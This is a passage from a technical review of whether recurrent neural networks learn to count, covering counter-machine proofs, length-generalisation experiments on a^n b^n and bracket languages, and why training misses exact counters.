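The first row follows from the argument that a single SRN unit with a positive recurrent weight cannot cycle. The argument still holds with rounding because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The full proof extends the argument to several layers and to mixtures of symbols.

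A negative multiplier allows a cycle of length 2, as a negative recurrent weight does in an SRN, and two layers together can count modulo 4. Wraparound integers can cycle without a negative multiplier. Repeatedly adding 1 to an 8-bit integer takes it from 255 back to 0, which counts modulo 256.

Neither kind of arithmetic lets the model count modulo 3. An SRN does this with a ring of units, but diagonal updates rule out such a ring because each number depends only on its own past. For wraparound integers, the paper's proof excludes every modulus that is not a power of 2. This includes 6, so the abstract is too broad in claiming that the model can count modulo any even number.

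These results concern what some choice of weights can do. Nowak and colleagues make no claim about whether training would find those weights.

### What no counter can do

Even with perfect, unlimited counters, a real-time counter machine cannot recognise some simple languages. One example is the set of palindromes with a marker in the middle, such as abbxbba. The proof is another pigeonhole argument.

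1. Take a machine with s states and k counters, each of which changes by at most 1 per symbol. After n symbols, each counter is between -n and n, so the machine can be in at most s(2n + 1)^k different configurations.
2. There are 2^n possible first halves made of n a's and b's.
3. For large enough n, 2^n is the larger number, so two different halves u and v must leave the machine in the same configuration.
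4. If x and the reverse of u follow, the machine gives the same answer in both cases. But the string that began with u is a palindrome and the one that began with v is not.

With 10 states and 3 counters, the machine must fail by n = 20, where it has at most 689,210 configurations to distinguish 1,048,576 possible first halves. Adding counters only delays the failure. Merrill points out that a saturated LSTM has the same kind of limit because its number of states also grows only as a power of n. Counting how many symbols of each kind appear is not enough to recognize a palindrome, because their order also matters.

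The limit applies only in real time. *Bounded Counter Languages* (2012) describes a two-counter machine that recognises marked palindromes by moving back and forth over the input, in a number of steps proportional to n²/log n. It stores symbols as a binary number in one counter by doubling the count for each new symbol. To double the count, it empties one counter while adding 2 to the other for every 1 removed, which takes far more than one step per symbol.

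A network can have enough memory to reverse a string and still not learn to do it. Merrill trained networks to reverse random binary strings of about 10 symbols and tested them on strings of about 50. An LSTM scored 51.6%, close to guessing. Attention provides enough memory for the task because it lets a network look back at all its earlier states. An LSTM with attention got a perfect score on short strings but only 51.7% on the longer ones. A network with an explicit stack, from earlier work, scored 100%.

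## How far do trained networks actually count?

Theorems about counting describe the best weights a network could have, but training may find much worse ones. Since 2001, experimenters have measured how far networks learn to count by training them on short strings and testing them on increasingly long ones. In most of these experiments, the network predicts at every step which symbols could come next, and it passes the test on a string only if every prediction is right.

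### The first LSTM results

Gers and Schmidhuber, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, reported that LSTMs were, to their knowledge, the first recurrent networks to learn a^n b^n c^n, which takes two counters. In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used gradient descent to train ten LSTMs on that language, each with two memory cells and peephole connections. After training on strings with n up to 10, the networks were correct on strings up to n = 28 on average, and the best one up to n = 52. After training on n up to 40, they were correct up to n = 500, the largest value tested. Earlier recurrent networks had hardly gone beyond their training range. The best ones that Boden and Wiles trained on n up to 10 reached n = 12, and only in 8% of trials.

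The same LSTMs counted much further when trained with a method based on Kalman filters, which uses information from all earlier steps to choose each weight change. With one setting, networks trained on n up to 10 reached n = 434 on average and 2,743 at best. With another, one network reached 10,000, the largest n tested. Training took about 2,000 strings, compared with at least 20,000 for gradient descent.

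Gers and colleagues describe how such a network can find the end of the b's. One cell counts up for each a and down for each b, with slightly larger steps down than up, so that it drops below zero at the last b. If the cell adds 1 per a and subtracts 1.001 per b, it drops below zero at the last b up to about n = 1,000, and too early after that. A network that passes at n = 1,000 may therefore still have step sizes that are off by one part in a thousand.

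### LSTMs and GRUs on the same strings

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues trained one-layer LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units to accept or reject whole strings. For a^n b^n, the training strings went up to n = 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256. Beyond that its count was off by one, so it rejected a^n b^n and accepted a^n b^(n+1). The GRU took much longer to train and made mistakes inside its training range. It also accepted strings with one extra b from n = 39 and with two extra from n = 98. From n = 199 it rejected the correct string.

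The networks were trained on a^n b^n c^n strings with n up to 50. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to n = 100, then began to also accept strings with an extra b, and after n = 120 it rejected correct strings. The GRU wrongly accepted a string of 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's, and it rejected correct strings once n passed 63.

Weiss and colleagues also tested each network on 1,000 strings in which the number of each letter differed from a common n by at most 2. The LSTM scored 100% on a^n b^n and 98.6% on a^n b^n c^n, and the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. If the differences are spread evenly over the whole numbers from -2 to 2, only one in 5 of the a^n b^n strings and one in 25 of the a^n b^n c^n strings are valid. A network that rejected every string would then score about 80% and 96%, beating the GRU on the second language. The LSTM's perfect score on a^n b^n also depends on the test stopping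 at n = 200, before the network's first errors.

Weiss and colleagues describe a single network of each kind for each language, but results vary widely from run to run. Fun and colleagues trained 20 networks of each kind on a^n b^n with n up to 10. They tested each one repeatedly during training and recorded the largest n it ever reached.

| Network | Mean over runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2 units | 19.3 | 32 |
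| LSTM with peepholes, 2 units | 18.0, leaving out two runs | 433, and more than 100,000 in the two runs left out |
| GRU, 2 units | 5.2 | 40 |
| GRU, 3 units | 10.6 | 30 |

The GRU means are low partly because runs that never learned the training strings count as zero. The best GRU got slightly further than the best ordinary LSTM, so the LSTM's advantage here is that it learns more often. The two exceptional peephole networks had not failed when Fun and colleagues stopped testing at n = 100,100. If such a network counts in equal steps, the sizes of its upward and downward steps must match to about one part in 100,000. On a^n b^n c^n, with training up to n = 40, the best peephole network reached n = 936, the best ordinary LSTM 90 and the best GRU 52.

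*On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018) examines what this variation depends on. Ten LSTMs that differed only in their initial weights learned a^n b^n c^n from strings up to n = 50. They ended with similar training losses, but each first failed at a different n. LSTMs generalised best when all training lengths were equally common, and a wider range of training lengths also helped. Extra hidden units made the results steadier during training but didn't necessarily let the networks count further.

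One of their LSTMs had 36 hidden units, far more than a^n b^n requires. Given 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, it predicted the end of the string after the 997th b, three symbols early. Its count was off by only 0.3%, but it still failed the string, as a network that cannot count at all would.

### Several kinds of bracket

On strings of the form a^n b^n, a counter rises with each a and falls with each b, so it changes direction only once. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) tested languages that make counters change direction many times. One was Dyck-1, the balanced strings of a single kind of bracket. The other two, Shuffle-2 and Shuffle-6, interleave two or six kinds of bracket, and each kind only has to balance on its own, so ([)] is valid in Shuffle-2. A network can handle these languages with one counter per kind of bracket, because a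 closing bracket may come next exactly when the counter for its kind is above zero.

The networks had three hidden units for Dyck-1, four for Shuffle-2 and eight for Shuffle-6. They were trained on strings of up to 50 brackets and tested on strings of 52 to 100. The table gives the median percentage of test strings passed over ten runs, with the worst and best runs in brackets.

| Language | GRU | LSTM |
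|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 84.4 (67.7 to 95.6) | 100 (99.98 to 100) |
| Shuffle-2 | 93.1 (83.7 to 95.2) | 99.4 (96.8 to 99.98) |
| Shuffle-6 | 85.1 (52.0 to 97.3) | 98.1 (82.9 to 99.7) |

A single LSTM unit was enough to learn Dyck-1. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can perform unbounded counting, but their test strings were at most twice as long as the longest in training.

El-Naggar and colleagues checked this conclusion in 2022 with much longer strings. They trained one-cell LSTMs, GRUs and ReLU networks on the same kind of Dyck-1 data and tested them on 100 strings of 1,000 brackets. The table shows averages over ten networks of each kind. The ten ReLU networks are the best of 30, because many of the 30 didn't learn the task at all.

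| Network | Strings of 52 to 100 brackets passed | Mean position of first error in strings of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 917 |
| ReLU | 74.2% | 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% | 473 |

No LSTM or GRU passed the test on any string of length 1,000. One ReLU network passed on 4% of them, although ReLU networks were the least reliable on shorter strings.

The LSTMs could have miscounted within those 917 symbols and still made the right predictions, because the right prediction depends only on whether any bracket is open. An error in the count has no effect until the true count or the network's count reaches zero. For example, a network whose count is off by 10 still predicts correctly while 50 brackets are open.

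### The zigzag test

El-Naggar and colleagues therefore designed strings that reveal how the count goes wrong. Each string has 2,000 brackets and repeats a block of j opening brackets followed by j closing ones, with j between 10 and 1,000. With j = 500, the count should rise to 500, fall back to zero at position 1,000 and then repeat. They tested 60 networks of each kind, taken from different stages of training.

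| Network | Where it usually first fails | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | shortly before position 1,000 | the count reaches zero too early |
| ReLU | at position 1,000, sometimes earlier | the steps down are too small, or sometimes too large |
| GRU | soon after position 500 | the steps down are very large when the count is high |

A leaking forget gate produces the LSTM's pattern. With a gate value of 0.9999 and steps of exactly 1, the cell holds about 488 after 500 opening brackets. It keeps leaking during the closing brackets and reaches zero around position 976.

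The count in a ReLU unit doesn't decay if the unit's recurrent weight is 1, but the amount it adds for each opening bracket may differ from the amount it subtracts for each closing one. Suppose the input is 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. If the unit adds 1 and subtracts 0.99, it still holds 5 at position 1,000, and the network wrongly predicts that another closing bracket could follow. If it subtracts 1.01, it reaches zero around position 995, about five brackets too early.

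The GRU fails much sooner because its state approaches an upper limit. With the update gate fixed at 0.9, the state drops below zero at position 507.

LSTMs and GRUs did better on the strings with smaller j, although all the strings were equally long, so their performance depends on how high the count goes as well as on the number of symbols. The ReLU networks did not show this dependence on depth. While its count is above zero, a ReLU counter with a recurrent weight of 1 only adds and subtracts, so its error depends on how many brackets of each kind it has read, not on their order.

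### Larger searches and a recent reproduction

Poor training settings could explain some of these failures. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, tried 3,360 combinations of settings and random seeds for an LSTM with three hidden units and chose the network with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. It was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was right up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. An LSTM of the same size with weights set by hand was right for every n up to 1,500, the largest n tested.

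Lan and colleagues selected their network using a validation set that contained every n from 22 to 71, and the network failed on strings only slightly longer than these. This suggests that the search found a network whose error was just small enough for the validation lengths. The network still predicted 77.3% of the predictable symbols correctly over all n up to 1,500, so per-symbol accuracy can make a network look much better at counting than per-string accuracy does.

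An informal reproduction of the 2001 experiments, cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, gives similar results to the originals. It trains peephole LSTMs, but no SRNs, on n up to 10 with a more modern version of gradient descent. Across five random seeds, the a^n b^n networks reached between n = 65 and n = 100, the highest value tested. The a^n b^n c^n networks reached between 18 and 29, close to the average of 28 that Gers and colleagues reported.

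### The simple recurrent network in these tests

Many of the experiments cited on this subject did not include an SRN. Weiss and colleagues infer its behaviour from theory, and neither El-Naggar and colleagues nor Fun and colleagues trained one. Schmidhuber and Gers (2002) compared SRNs with LSTMs directly in *Learning Nonregular Languages*, a reply to an article by Rodriguez. Later direct tests have given sharply different results on how well SRNs count.

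Suzgun and colleagues reported the worst results in 2019. They trained tanh SRNs alongside LSTMs and GRUs with the same numbers of hidden units.

| Language | Training strings passed, median | Strings of 52 to 100 passed, median | Strings of 52 to 100 passed, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 47.0% | 7.2% | 24.4% |
| Shuffle-2 | 58.2% | 2.8% | 25.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | 44.5% | 0.15% | 0.64% |

These SRNs failed about half of the strings they had trained on, and even the best Dyck-1 run passed only 76% of them. Their scores on longer strings are therefore weak evidence of how far an SRN can extend a count it has learned. The scores also can't reflect a hard limit of the architecture, since a string of 50 brackets has at most 25 open at once, and a single tanh unit with small enough steps can count that far. The experiment does show that very small SRNs are much harder to train on this task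 than LSTMs of the same width.

Other SRNs did far better. Merrill's two-unit SRNs, without noise, and Chang and Bisk's larger ones counted correctly at about twice their training lengths. The three experiments differ in network size, task and training lengths, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most.

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, compared larger SRNs and LSTMs, each with five layers and about 64,000 parameters. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. One language, Majority, contains the strings of 0's and 1's with more 1's than 0's, so recognizing it requires a counter. On Majority, the SRNs scored 90% on average and the LSTMs 95%. When they also used strings of up to 80 symbols to guide training and select networks, the best SRN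 scored 95% and the best LSTM 100%.

An SRN's 95% on Majority at more than ten times the training length doesn't show that it counts exactly, because Majority often requires only a rough count. In a random string of 500 symbols, the numbers of 0's and 1's typically differ by about 20, so a network can usually pick the larger one even if its count is a little off. In Dyck-1 and a^n b^n, a count that is off by 1 can lead to the wrong answer.

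On several tasks that need only finitely many states, the SRNs matched or beat the LSTMs.

| Task | SRN, mean | LSTM, mean | SRN, best | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Two kinds of bracket, at most three deep | 95% | 91% | 100% | 98% |
| Position on a five-step cycle | 93% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| PARITY | 71% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% |

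PARITY is an exception in the averages, though the best SRN solved it completely. The overall pattern fits squashing, which erases small differences between counts but also keeps a finite set of states distinct over long inputs.

### Length tracking in translation

Networks also learn to track length without being explicitly trained to count. Translation systems of the 2010s typically used an encoder LSTM to read a sentence and a decoder LSTM to write the translation. The decoder had to determine when to stop. *Why Neural Translations Are the Right Length* (Shi, Knight and Yuret, 2016) examined the inner workings of such systems to find what controlled when the decoder stopped.

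Some trained encoder-decoder networks contain single units that count. A unit's activation falls with every word the encoder reads and rises with every word the decoder writes. Around the time it returns to zero, the probability of ending the sentence jumps. This is the a^n b^n counter with the signs reversed. Fun and colleagues note that the finding extends to a full-scale English-to-French system, whose LSTM tracks length in its cell state.

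The result shows that additive counting is useful to LSTMs on real text, but it is weak evidence of exact counting, because a translation may be a word longer or shorter than its source and still be correct, and most sentences have only a few dozen words. Weiss and colleagues state in their conference slides that LSTMs capture the length of translations better than GRUs, which would fit the difference between the two on a^n b^n.

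In their 2019 bracket experiments, Suzgun and colleagues also found LSTM units that counted the total length of the input, although the task required only the number of open brackets of each kind.

### Twice the training length, or any length?

The claim that LSTMs can count means different things in different studies. The table compares how far beyond its training range each network went.

| Source | Network | Language | Largest n in training | Right up to n = | Ratio |
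|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | GRU | a^n b^n | 100 | 38 | 0.4 |
| Weiss and colleagues | LSTM | a^n b^n | 100 | 256 | 2.6 |
| Fun and colleagues | LSTM, best of 20 | a^n b^n | 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Lan and colleagues | LSTM, best of 3,360 | a^n b^n | 21 | 72 | 3.4 |
| Gers and colleagues | LSTM with peepholes, best of 10 | a^n b^n c^n | 10 | 52 | 5.2 |
| Gers and colleagues | the same, with Kalman filter, best run | a^n b^n c^n | 10 | 10,000 (end of test) | at least 1,000 |
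| Fun and colleagues | LSTM with peepholes, best 2 of 20 | a^n b^n | 10 | 100,100 (end of test) | at least 10,000 |

LSTMs without peepholes reached about three times their training range, even after a large search for the best settings. This is consistent with the Dyck-1 experiments, where LSTMs were nearly perfect at twice the training length but failed at twenty times. In every study that trained both, LSTMs did better than GRUs on average, though the best LSTM run did not always beat the best GRU run.

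The networks with the highest ratios all had peepholes, which pass the count to the gates before the tanh squashes it. Peepholes may have made such long counts possible, but they didn't make them likely. Apart from two exceptional runs, Fun and colleagues' peephole networks did no better on average than their ordinary LSTMs.

Fun and colleagues conclude that their two best networks have solved a^n b^n. Testing can't establish this, because a network whose steps up and down differ in size by one part in a million would pass at n = 100,000 and fail at some larger n. Examining the weights can settle the question. Lan and colleagues could show that their hand-built LSTM is right for every n, up to the limits of the number format, because its saturated gates make every step up and down exactly the same size.

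## Why does training miss the exact counter?

Training usually comes close to the equal steps and zero leak of a hand-built counter but doesn't match them exactly, and the remaining error grows with every symbol.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each a adds 0.99 to a counter and each b removes 0.98. Each pair leaves 0.01 behind, so n pairs leave 0.01n. After 10 pairs the counter holds 0.1, which an output function can easily treat as zero, but after 98 it holds 0.98, so the network predicts one b too many.

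A leak behaves differently. Take an LSTM cell with steps of exactly 1 and -1 but a forget gate of 0.999. After n a's it holds

1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + ... + 0.999^(n-1) = 1,000 × (1 - 0.999^n)

which stays below the leaking cell's ceiling of 1/(1 - f), here 1,000. After 100 a's the cell holds 95.2. Each b then replaces the count c with 0.999c - 1. Adding 1,000 to the new count gives 0.999 × (c + 1,000), so each b simply multiplies c + 1,000 by 0.999. After m b's the cell holds

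1,095.2 × 0.999^m - 1,000

This is zero at m = 90.9. The count therefore falls below zero at the 91st b, nine symbols too early.

A leak, unlike unequal steps, causes a larger error when the count is high. With the forget gate at 0.999, the counter ends with an error of -2.4 after 50 a's followed by 50 b's, but only -0.05 after 50 repetitions of ab.

### The exact conditions, and how close training came

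*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) identifies the weights that make the simplest possible recurrent network, with one unit and no squashing function, count exactly. At each bracket, the network multiplies its state by U, then adds p for an opening bracket or q for a closing one. To count exactly, it must end with a state of zero if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order, and a nonzero state otherwise. The network does this if and only if U = 1 and q = -p, with p not zero.

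The proof that these conditions are necessary takes only a few short strings.

1. A single bracket must not leave the state at zero, so neither p nor q is zero.
2. The string must leave it at zero, so Up + q = 0. This also means that U is not zero.
3. The strings (()) and() must both end at zero. Their final states are U³p + U²p + Uq + q and U³p + U²q + Up + q. Setting these equal and simplifying gives (U - 1)(p - q) = 0.
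4. So either U = 1 or p = q. If p = q, step 2 makes U equal to -1, but then (( also ends at zero, which is wrong. That leaves U = 1, and step 2 gives q = -p.

Conversely, with these weights the state is always p times the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones.

The proof uses only strings of at most four brackets. If a network of this kind reached exactly zero on those strings when it should, and only then, it would count correctly at any length. But training only requires the output to be on the right side of a boundary, and many inexact weights achieve that on short strings.

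El-Naggar and colleagues trained such networks on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets. One task was to classify whether a string had more opening than closing brackets, and another was to classify whether it had more, equally many or fewer. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs for networks without a trainable bias in the recurrent unit.

| Training length | Two classes, 20 brackets | Two classes, 50 brackets | Three classes, 20 brackets | Three classes, 50 brackets |
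|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.2% | 69.0% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 89.3% | 79.5% | 67.2% |
| 8 | 96.9% | 92.7% | 94.4% | 85.7% |

Every run was perfect on its training strings, except for the three-class networks trained on length 2. The weights came closer to the exact conditions as the training strings got longer, but didn't reach them. The 67.2% is close to the 66.7% that a network would score if the three classes were equally common and it missed every balanced string but got everything else right. By length 50, the networks trained on four brackets probably no longer represented zero exactly and tracked only roughly which bracket was in the majority.

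In the two-class networks, closing brackets weighed slightly more than opening ones on average. This is probably because an exact counter leaves a balanced string at zero, on the boundary between the classes, and heavier closing brackets push it onto the correct side. The three-class networks, which have no boundary at zero, did not show this bias.

### What short strings leave undecided

For a ReLU unit, the exact conditions are almost the same: p must be positive, q must be -p and U must be 1. The proof is different because it needs arbitrarily long strings. A ReLU's output can't go below zero, so if the step down is slightly too large, the output is still zero when the count returns to zero. Suppose a unit with U = 1 adds 1 for an opening bracket and subtracts 1.001 for a closing one. With one bracket still open after k closing ones, it holds 1 - 0.001k, which is positive while k is below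 1,000. This unit is right at every position of every valid Dyck-1 string of up to 2,000 brackets, so no number of 50-bracket training strings can distinguish it from an exact counter.

Two errors can also hide each other. After n opening and n closing brackets, a linear unit holds

(pU^n + q)(1 + U + ... + U^(n-1))

This is zero for one particular n if q = -pU^n. With U = 0.999 and p = 1, a step down of 0.990 makes the count exact at n = 10 and at most 0.025 off for any smaller n. The error exceeds 0.5 from n = 29 onward. Training on n up to 10 therefore does little to correct the leak or the unequal steps, because their effects nearly cancel.

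Trained networks show signs of this. El-Naggar's doctoral thesis, *What Really Counts* (2024), plots the weights of the best ReLU units trained on Dyck-1. The recurrent weights tended to be slightly above 1, which inflates the count, and closing brackets tended to weigh slightly more than opening ones, which reduces it again.

Long strings are also rare in most training sets. When Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs on a^n b^n, they built each string by adding another pair with probability 0.7 and otherwise stopping. Their best network failed from n = 73. The chance of drawing a string that long is 0.7^73, or about one in 200 billion, so even with unlimited data of this kind, the network's error would barely raise the training loss.

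### The lowest loss lies elsewhere

The exact counter does not always have a lower loss than its neighbours, so more training will not necessarily find it. El-Naggar tested this by starting from an exact ReLU counter and varying its weights in small increments, the recurrent weight between 0.9995 and 1.0005 and the step up between 0.98 and 1.02. The exact counter got furthest on strings of 1,000 brackets, but other weights gave the lowest loss on short strings, both for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

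Training did not preserve the exact counter even when it started from the exact weights. The exact network passed every test string. After further training with squared error, ten copies of it passed on average 95% of their own training strings and 1% of the strings of 1,000 brackets. With cross-entropy, the averages were 100% and 3%. Training with squared error therefore made the networks worse even on their own training strings, measured by correct answers rather than loss.

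El-Naggar gives no explanation for the mismatch. It may arise partly because these losses reward confidence as well as correctness. A sigmoid output never reaches 0 or 1, so even an exact counter has some loss left to reduce. In El-Naggar's exact network, the output at a count of zero is 0.38, where the target is 0. While a bracket is open, the target is 1, and a state that is slightly too high moves the output closer to 1. About 95% of positions in the training strings have an open bracket, so weights that inflate the count can reduce the loss at those positions by more than they increase it at the few where the count should be zero.

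A related experiment in the thesis supports this. Linear and ReLU networks that started with exact weights kept them when the output was clipped to between 0 and 1 instead of passed through a sigmoid. A clipped output can equal its target exactly, so an exact counter can have zero loss and therefore no gradient to change its weights. However, networks that started with random weights learned to count less well with clipping than with the sigmoid.

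Lan and colleagues found that their hand-built LSTM and the best trained one had practically the same training cross-entropy, 0.358. The best network trained without early stopping had a slightly lower loss, 0.357, but its accuracy on the predictable symbols of the test strings was only 65%, against 77% for the network that stopped early. A network can achieve a lower loss than the exact counter by fitting accidents of the sample, such as one length being slightly overrepresented.

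Standard regularisation makes the problem worse. L1 and L2 regularisation penalise large weights, on the theory that small weights mean a simple solution. But an LSTM needs large weights to saturate its gates, and the hand-built network uses weights of 127. With a weak L2 penalty, the lowest total loss that Lan and colleagues found near the exact network was about 37,000, compared with 42 near the trained one. Smaller weights would also saturate the gates in 32-bit arithmetic, but the penalty would still favour gates that are not fully saturated.

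Validation loss therefore doesn't reliably predict how far a network can count. In 2022, El-Naggar and colleagues compared it with the position of the first error in strings of 1,000 brackets. Validation loss accounted for 51% of the variation in that position among LSTMs, 22% among GRUs and 9% among ReLU networks. The researchers also trained some networks for 100 epochs instead of 30 and saw no further benefit.

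### A count that the classifier cannot see

An LSTM has a further difficulty, because the loss depends on the cell state only through its squashed copy, the hidden state. Dave and colleagues tracked both states in LSTMs trained on Dyck-1. During a run of opening brackets, the cell state moved steadily in one direction, as a counter should, while the hidden state saturated at -1. When a closing bracket arrived, the count in the cell collapsed instead of going back by one step, and from then on the two states moved together. They attribute this to the training objective, which does not directly reward a stable count in the cell.

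The direct signal is weak because tanh is nearly flat at high counts. At a count of 3, a small change in the cell produces a change in tanh only about 1% as large. At 5 the change is 0.02% as large, and at 10 it is less than a millionth of a percent. Corrections to a high count must therefore come almost entirely from later steps, when the count is back near zero, and they must pass through every forget gate in between.

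Training on near misses, such as strings with one b too many, doesn't ensure that a network learns to count exactly, even though these are the strings an inexact counter gets wrong. The LSTMs that averaged 74% on near misses of a^n b^n c^n had near misses in their training data too. Their ten runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points and a best score of 87%. Changing how the weights were initialised didn't solve the problem either. Three initialisation methods gave averages between 68% and 79% on near misses of a^n b^n c^n d^n.

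Dave and colleagues also tested a second-order network, which multiplies the input by the previous state. It averaged 82% on the near misses of a^n b^n c^n and varied much less from run to run, even though they consider it to have no counting mechanism. The LSTM's higher scores on easier negative examples therefore probably do not come from its counter.

### Longer training strings

The simplest remedy is to train on longer strings, which helped the linear networks at almost every step from 2 to 8 brackets. El-Naggar also found that networks that started with exact weights lost them less drastically when trained on longer strings.

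Training on longer strings requires a more precise counter, but not an exact one. To keep the error on a^n b^n below half a count at n = 10, the steps may differ by at most about 0.05 and the forget gate may fall short of 1 by at most about 0.005. At n = 1,000, these limits are 0.0005 and 0.0000005. A network that barely meets these limits still fails at a somewhat larger n. Longer strings also take more computation, and gradients have to travel through more time steps.

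### A built-in counter with artificial gradients

Another option is to give the network a counter that cannot drift. El-Naggar built a module that stores a whole number and has two inputs, "push" and "pop". Each input takes effect only when it exceeds its threshold, and if both do, only the larger one takes effect. A push changes the count by exactly +1 and a pop by exactly -1. If the count is zero, a pop leaves it unchanged and raises a second number, which records failed pops.

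Ordinary gradient descent can't train the layers that control this module, because a small change in an input usually changes nothing and occasionally changes the count by a whole unit. El-Naggar therefore assigned artificial gradients for training. The gradient of the count is 1 with respect to the push and, if the count is above zero, -1 with respect to the pop. Otherwise, a stronger pop is treated as raising the number of failed pops.

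The networks trained on Dyck-1 strings of 2 and 4 brackets and had to classify strings of up to 12 as valid or invalid. The best ordinary network, an LSTM with three units, averaged 80.1% on the longer set. A network whose only recurrent part was the module averaged 85.2% with a clipped output, though individual runs ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. With a sigmoid output and no biases, it averaged 55%. When this sigmoid version started with correct weights in all its layers, training reduced its accuracy to chance, even though the counter itself was still perfect. With the input layer held fixed, so that the network only had to learn to read the count, every sigmoid run scored 100%.

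With the module, the hard part is therefore learning when to push and pop rather than keeping a count. The network also has to be trained without true gradients, and its designer has to decide in advance that the task needs a counter. The module's main advantage is that its count would still be exact after a million brackets, but strings of 12 are too short to show this.

### Rewarding short descriptions

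The remaining remedy changes the training objective. Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), the best network minimises the sum of the bits needed to write down the network and the bits needed to encode the training data using its predictions. The second term is essentially the usual cross-entropy. The first penalises complicated weights, whether large or small.

Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits. By the same rule, a step of 0.99 takes 31 bits and one of -0.98 takes 27, while 1 and -1 take only a few. An exact counter therefore takes fewer bits to describe than a nearly exact one, and a weight like 0.99 is worthwhile only if it saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the description of the network.

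*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) used this objective to find networks from scratch. Gradient descent doesn't work here because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes. Lan, Geyer and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which mutated 125,000 small networks over 25,000 generations, changing their connections and activation functions as well as their weights. From 500 training strings, it found networks that were 100% accurate on a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and Dyck-1. These networks were small enough that the team could prove them correct at every length. With 100 strings, the search still succeeded on a^n b^n but reached only 70% accuracy on Dyck-1.

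For comparison, they trained SRNs, LSTMs and GRUs by gradient descent in 84 configurations. The best network on a^n b^n was an SRN with two units, which got 99.8% of the predictable symbols right, compared with 100% for the exact network. A network that predicted another b after every b, and never the end of the string, would also score 99.8% on all strings up to n = 1,000, so a network can reach this score without counting. The SRN's cross-entropy was twice the optimum, which also suggests that it did not count exactly.

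The later work on LSTMs supports the MDL objective but doesn't provide a way to train with it. Lan and colleagues calculated the MDL score for their hand-built exact network and for networks with similar weights. The exact network had the lowest score of these, about 3,900. The lowest score around the best trained network was about 5,900. They could examine only a small part of the possible weights, so an inexact network elsewhere may score even lower.

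Abudy and colleagues started the genetic algorithm from an exact network and compared objectives. On Dyck-1, the search kept a network within 0.1% of the optimal test loss when the objective was MDL. With L1, L2 or no regularisation, it moved to networks whose loss was 7.5% to 15.1% above the optimum, so replacing gradient descent with another search method is not enough unless the objective also changes. Even for these tiny networks, each genetic search used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, whereas gradient descent took less than an hour on a personal computer.

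MDL did not always preserve exactness either. On Dyck-2, which has two kinds of bracket that must nest correctly and so requires a stack, the search replaced an exact network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits whose test loss was 2% above the optimum. The shorter network also predicted the training data slightly less well, but this added fewer bits than the shorter description saved.

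## Do newer recurrent models count better?

Many recurrent models of the 2020s update the hidden state without a squashing function. Their designers left it out for speed, but this also removes the upper limit on the count.

### Why recurrence returned

A transformer compares each item with every earlier one, so its work grows with the square of the input length. A recurrent network does the same amount of work for every item, however many came before. But older recurrent networks train inefficiently on modern chips, which can do thousands of calculations at once. An SRN needs h_99 before it can compute h_100, so most of the chip sits idle.

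Without the tanh, the update is affine: it multiplies the old state by something and then adds something. Both may depend on the current item, but not on the state. For a single number, the update is

h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t

Two such updates in a row give

a_2 (a_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1) h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)

which is again one affine update. A computer can therefore merge steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4 and so on, all at the same time, and then merge the merged pairs. Ten rounds cover 1,024 steps. Two tanh updates in a row don't reduce to a single one in this way.

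State-space models are one of the main families of affine models. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) derives one by removing the squashing function from an SRN. It describes Mamba, a well-known state-space model, as a "cell-only LSTM". Mamba multiplies and adds as an LSTM's cell state does, but its gates depend only on the latest inputs, not on the hidden state. The table gives the updates of the relevant models.

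| Model | Update | What multiplies the old state |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t | the same matrix at every step |
| Mamba | h_t = a(x_t) h_{t-1} + b(x_t), separately for each number in the state | a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the item |
| RWKV-v6 | the same form as Mamba's | a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the item |
| DeltaNet | H_t = (I - β k kᵀ) H_{t-1} + β k vᵀ | a matrix that erases part of what the state holds |
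| Gated DeltaNet | as DeltaNet, but the old state also shrinks by a factor α | α times DeltaNet's matrix |

DeltaNet's state is a matrix that works like a lookup table. Each input item supplies a key k (a vector of length 1), a value v and a number β between 0 and 1. The update erases a fraction β of what the table holds under k and writes the same fraction of v in its place. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) reports that the open language model Qwen3-Next uses such updates, in runs of Gated DeltaNet layers that alternate with attention layers.

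### How the first of these models counted

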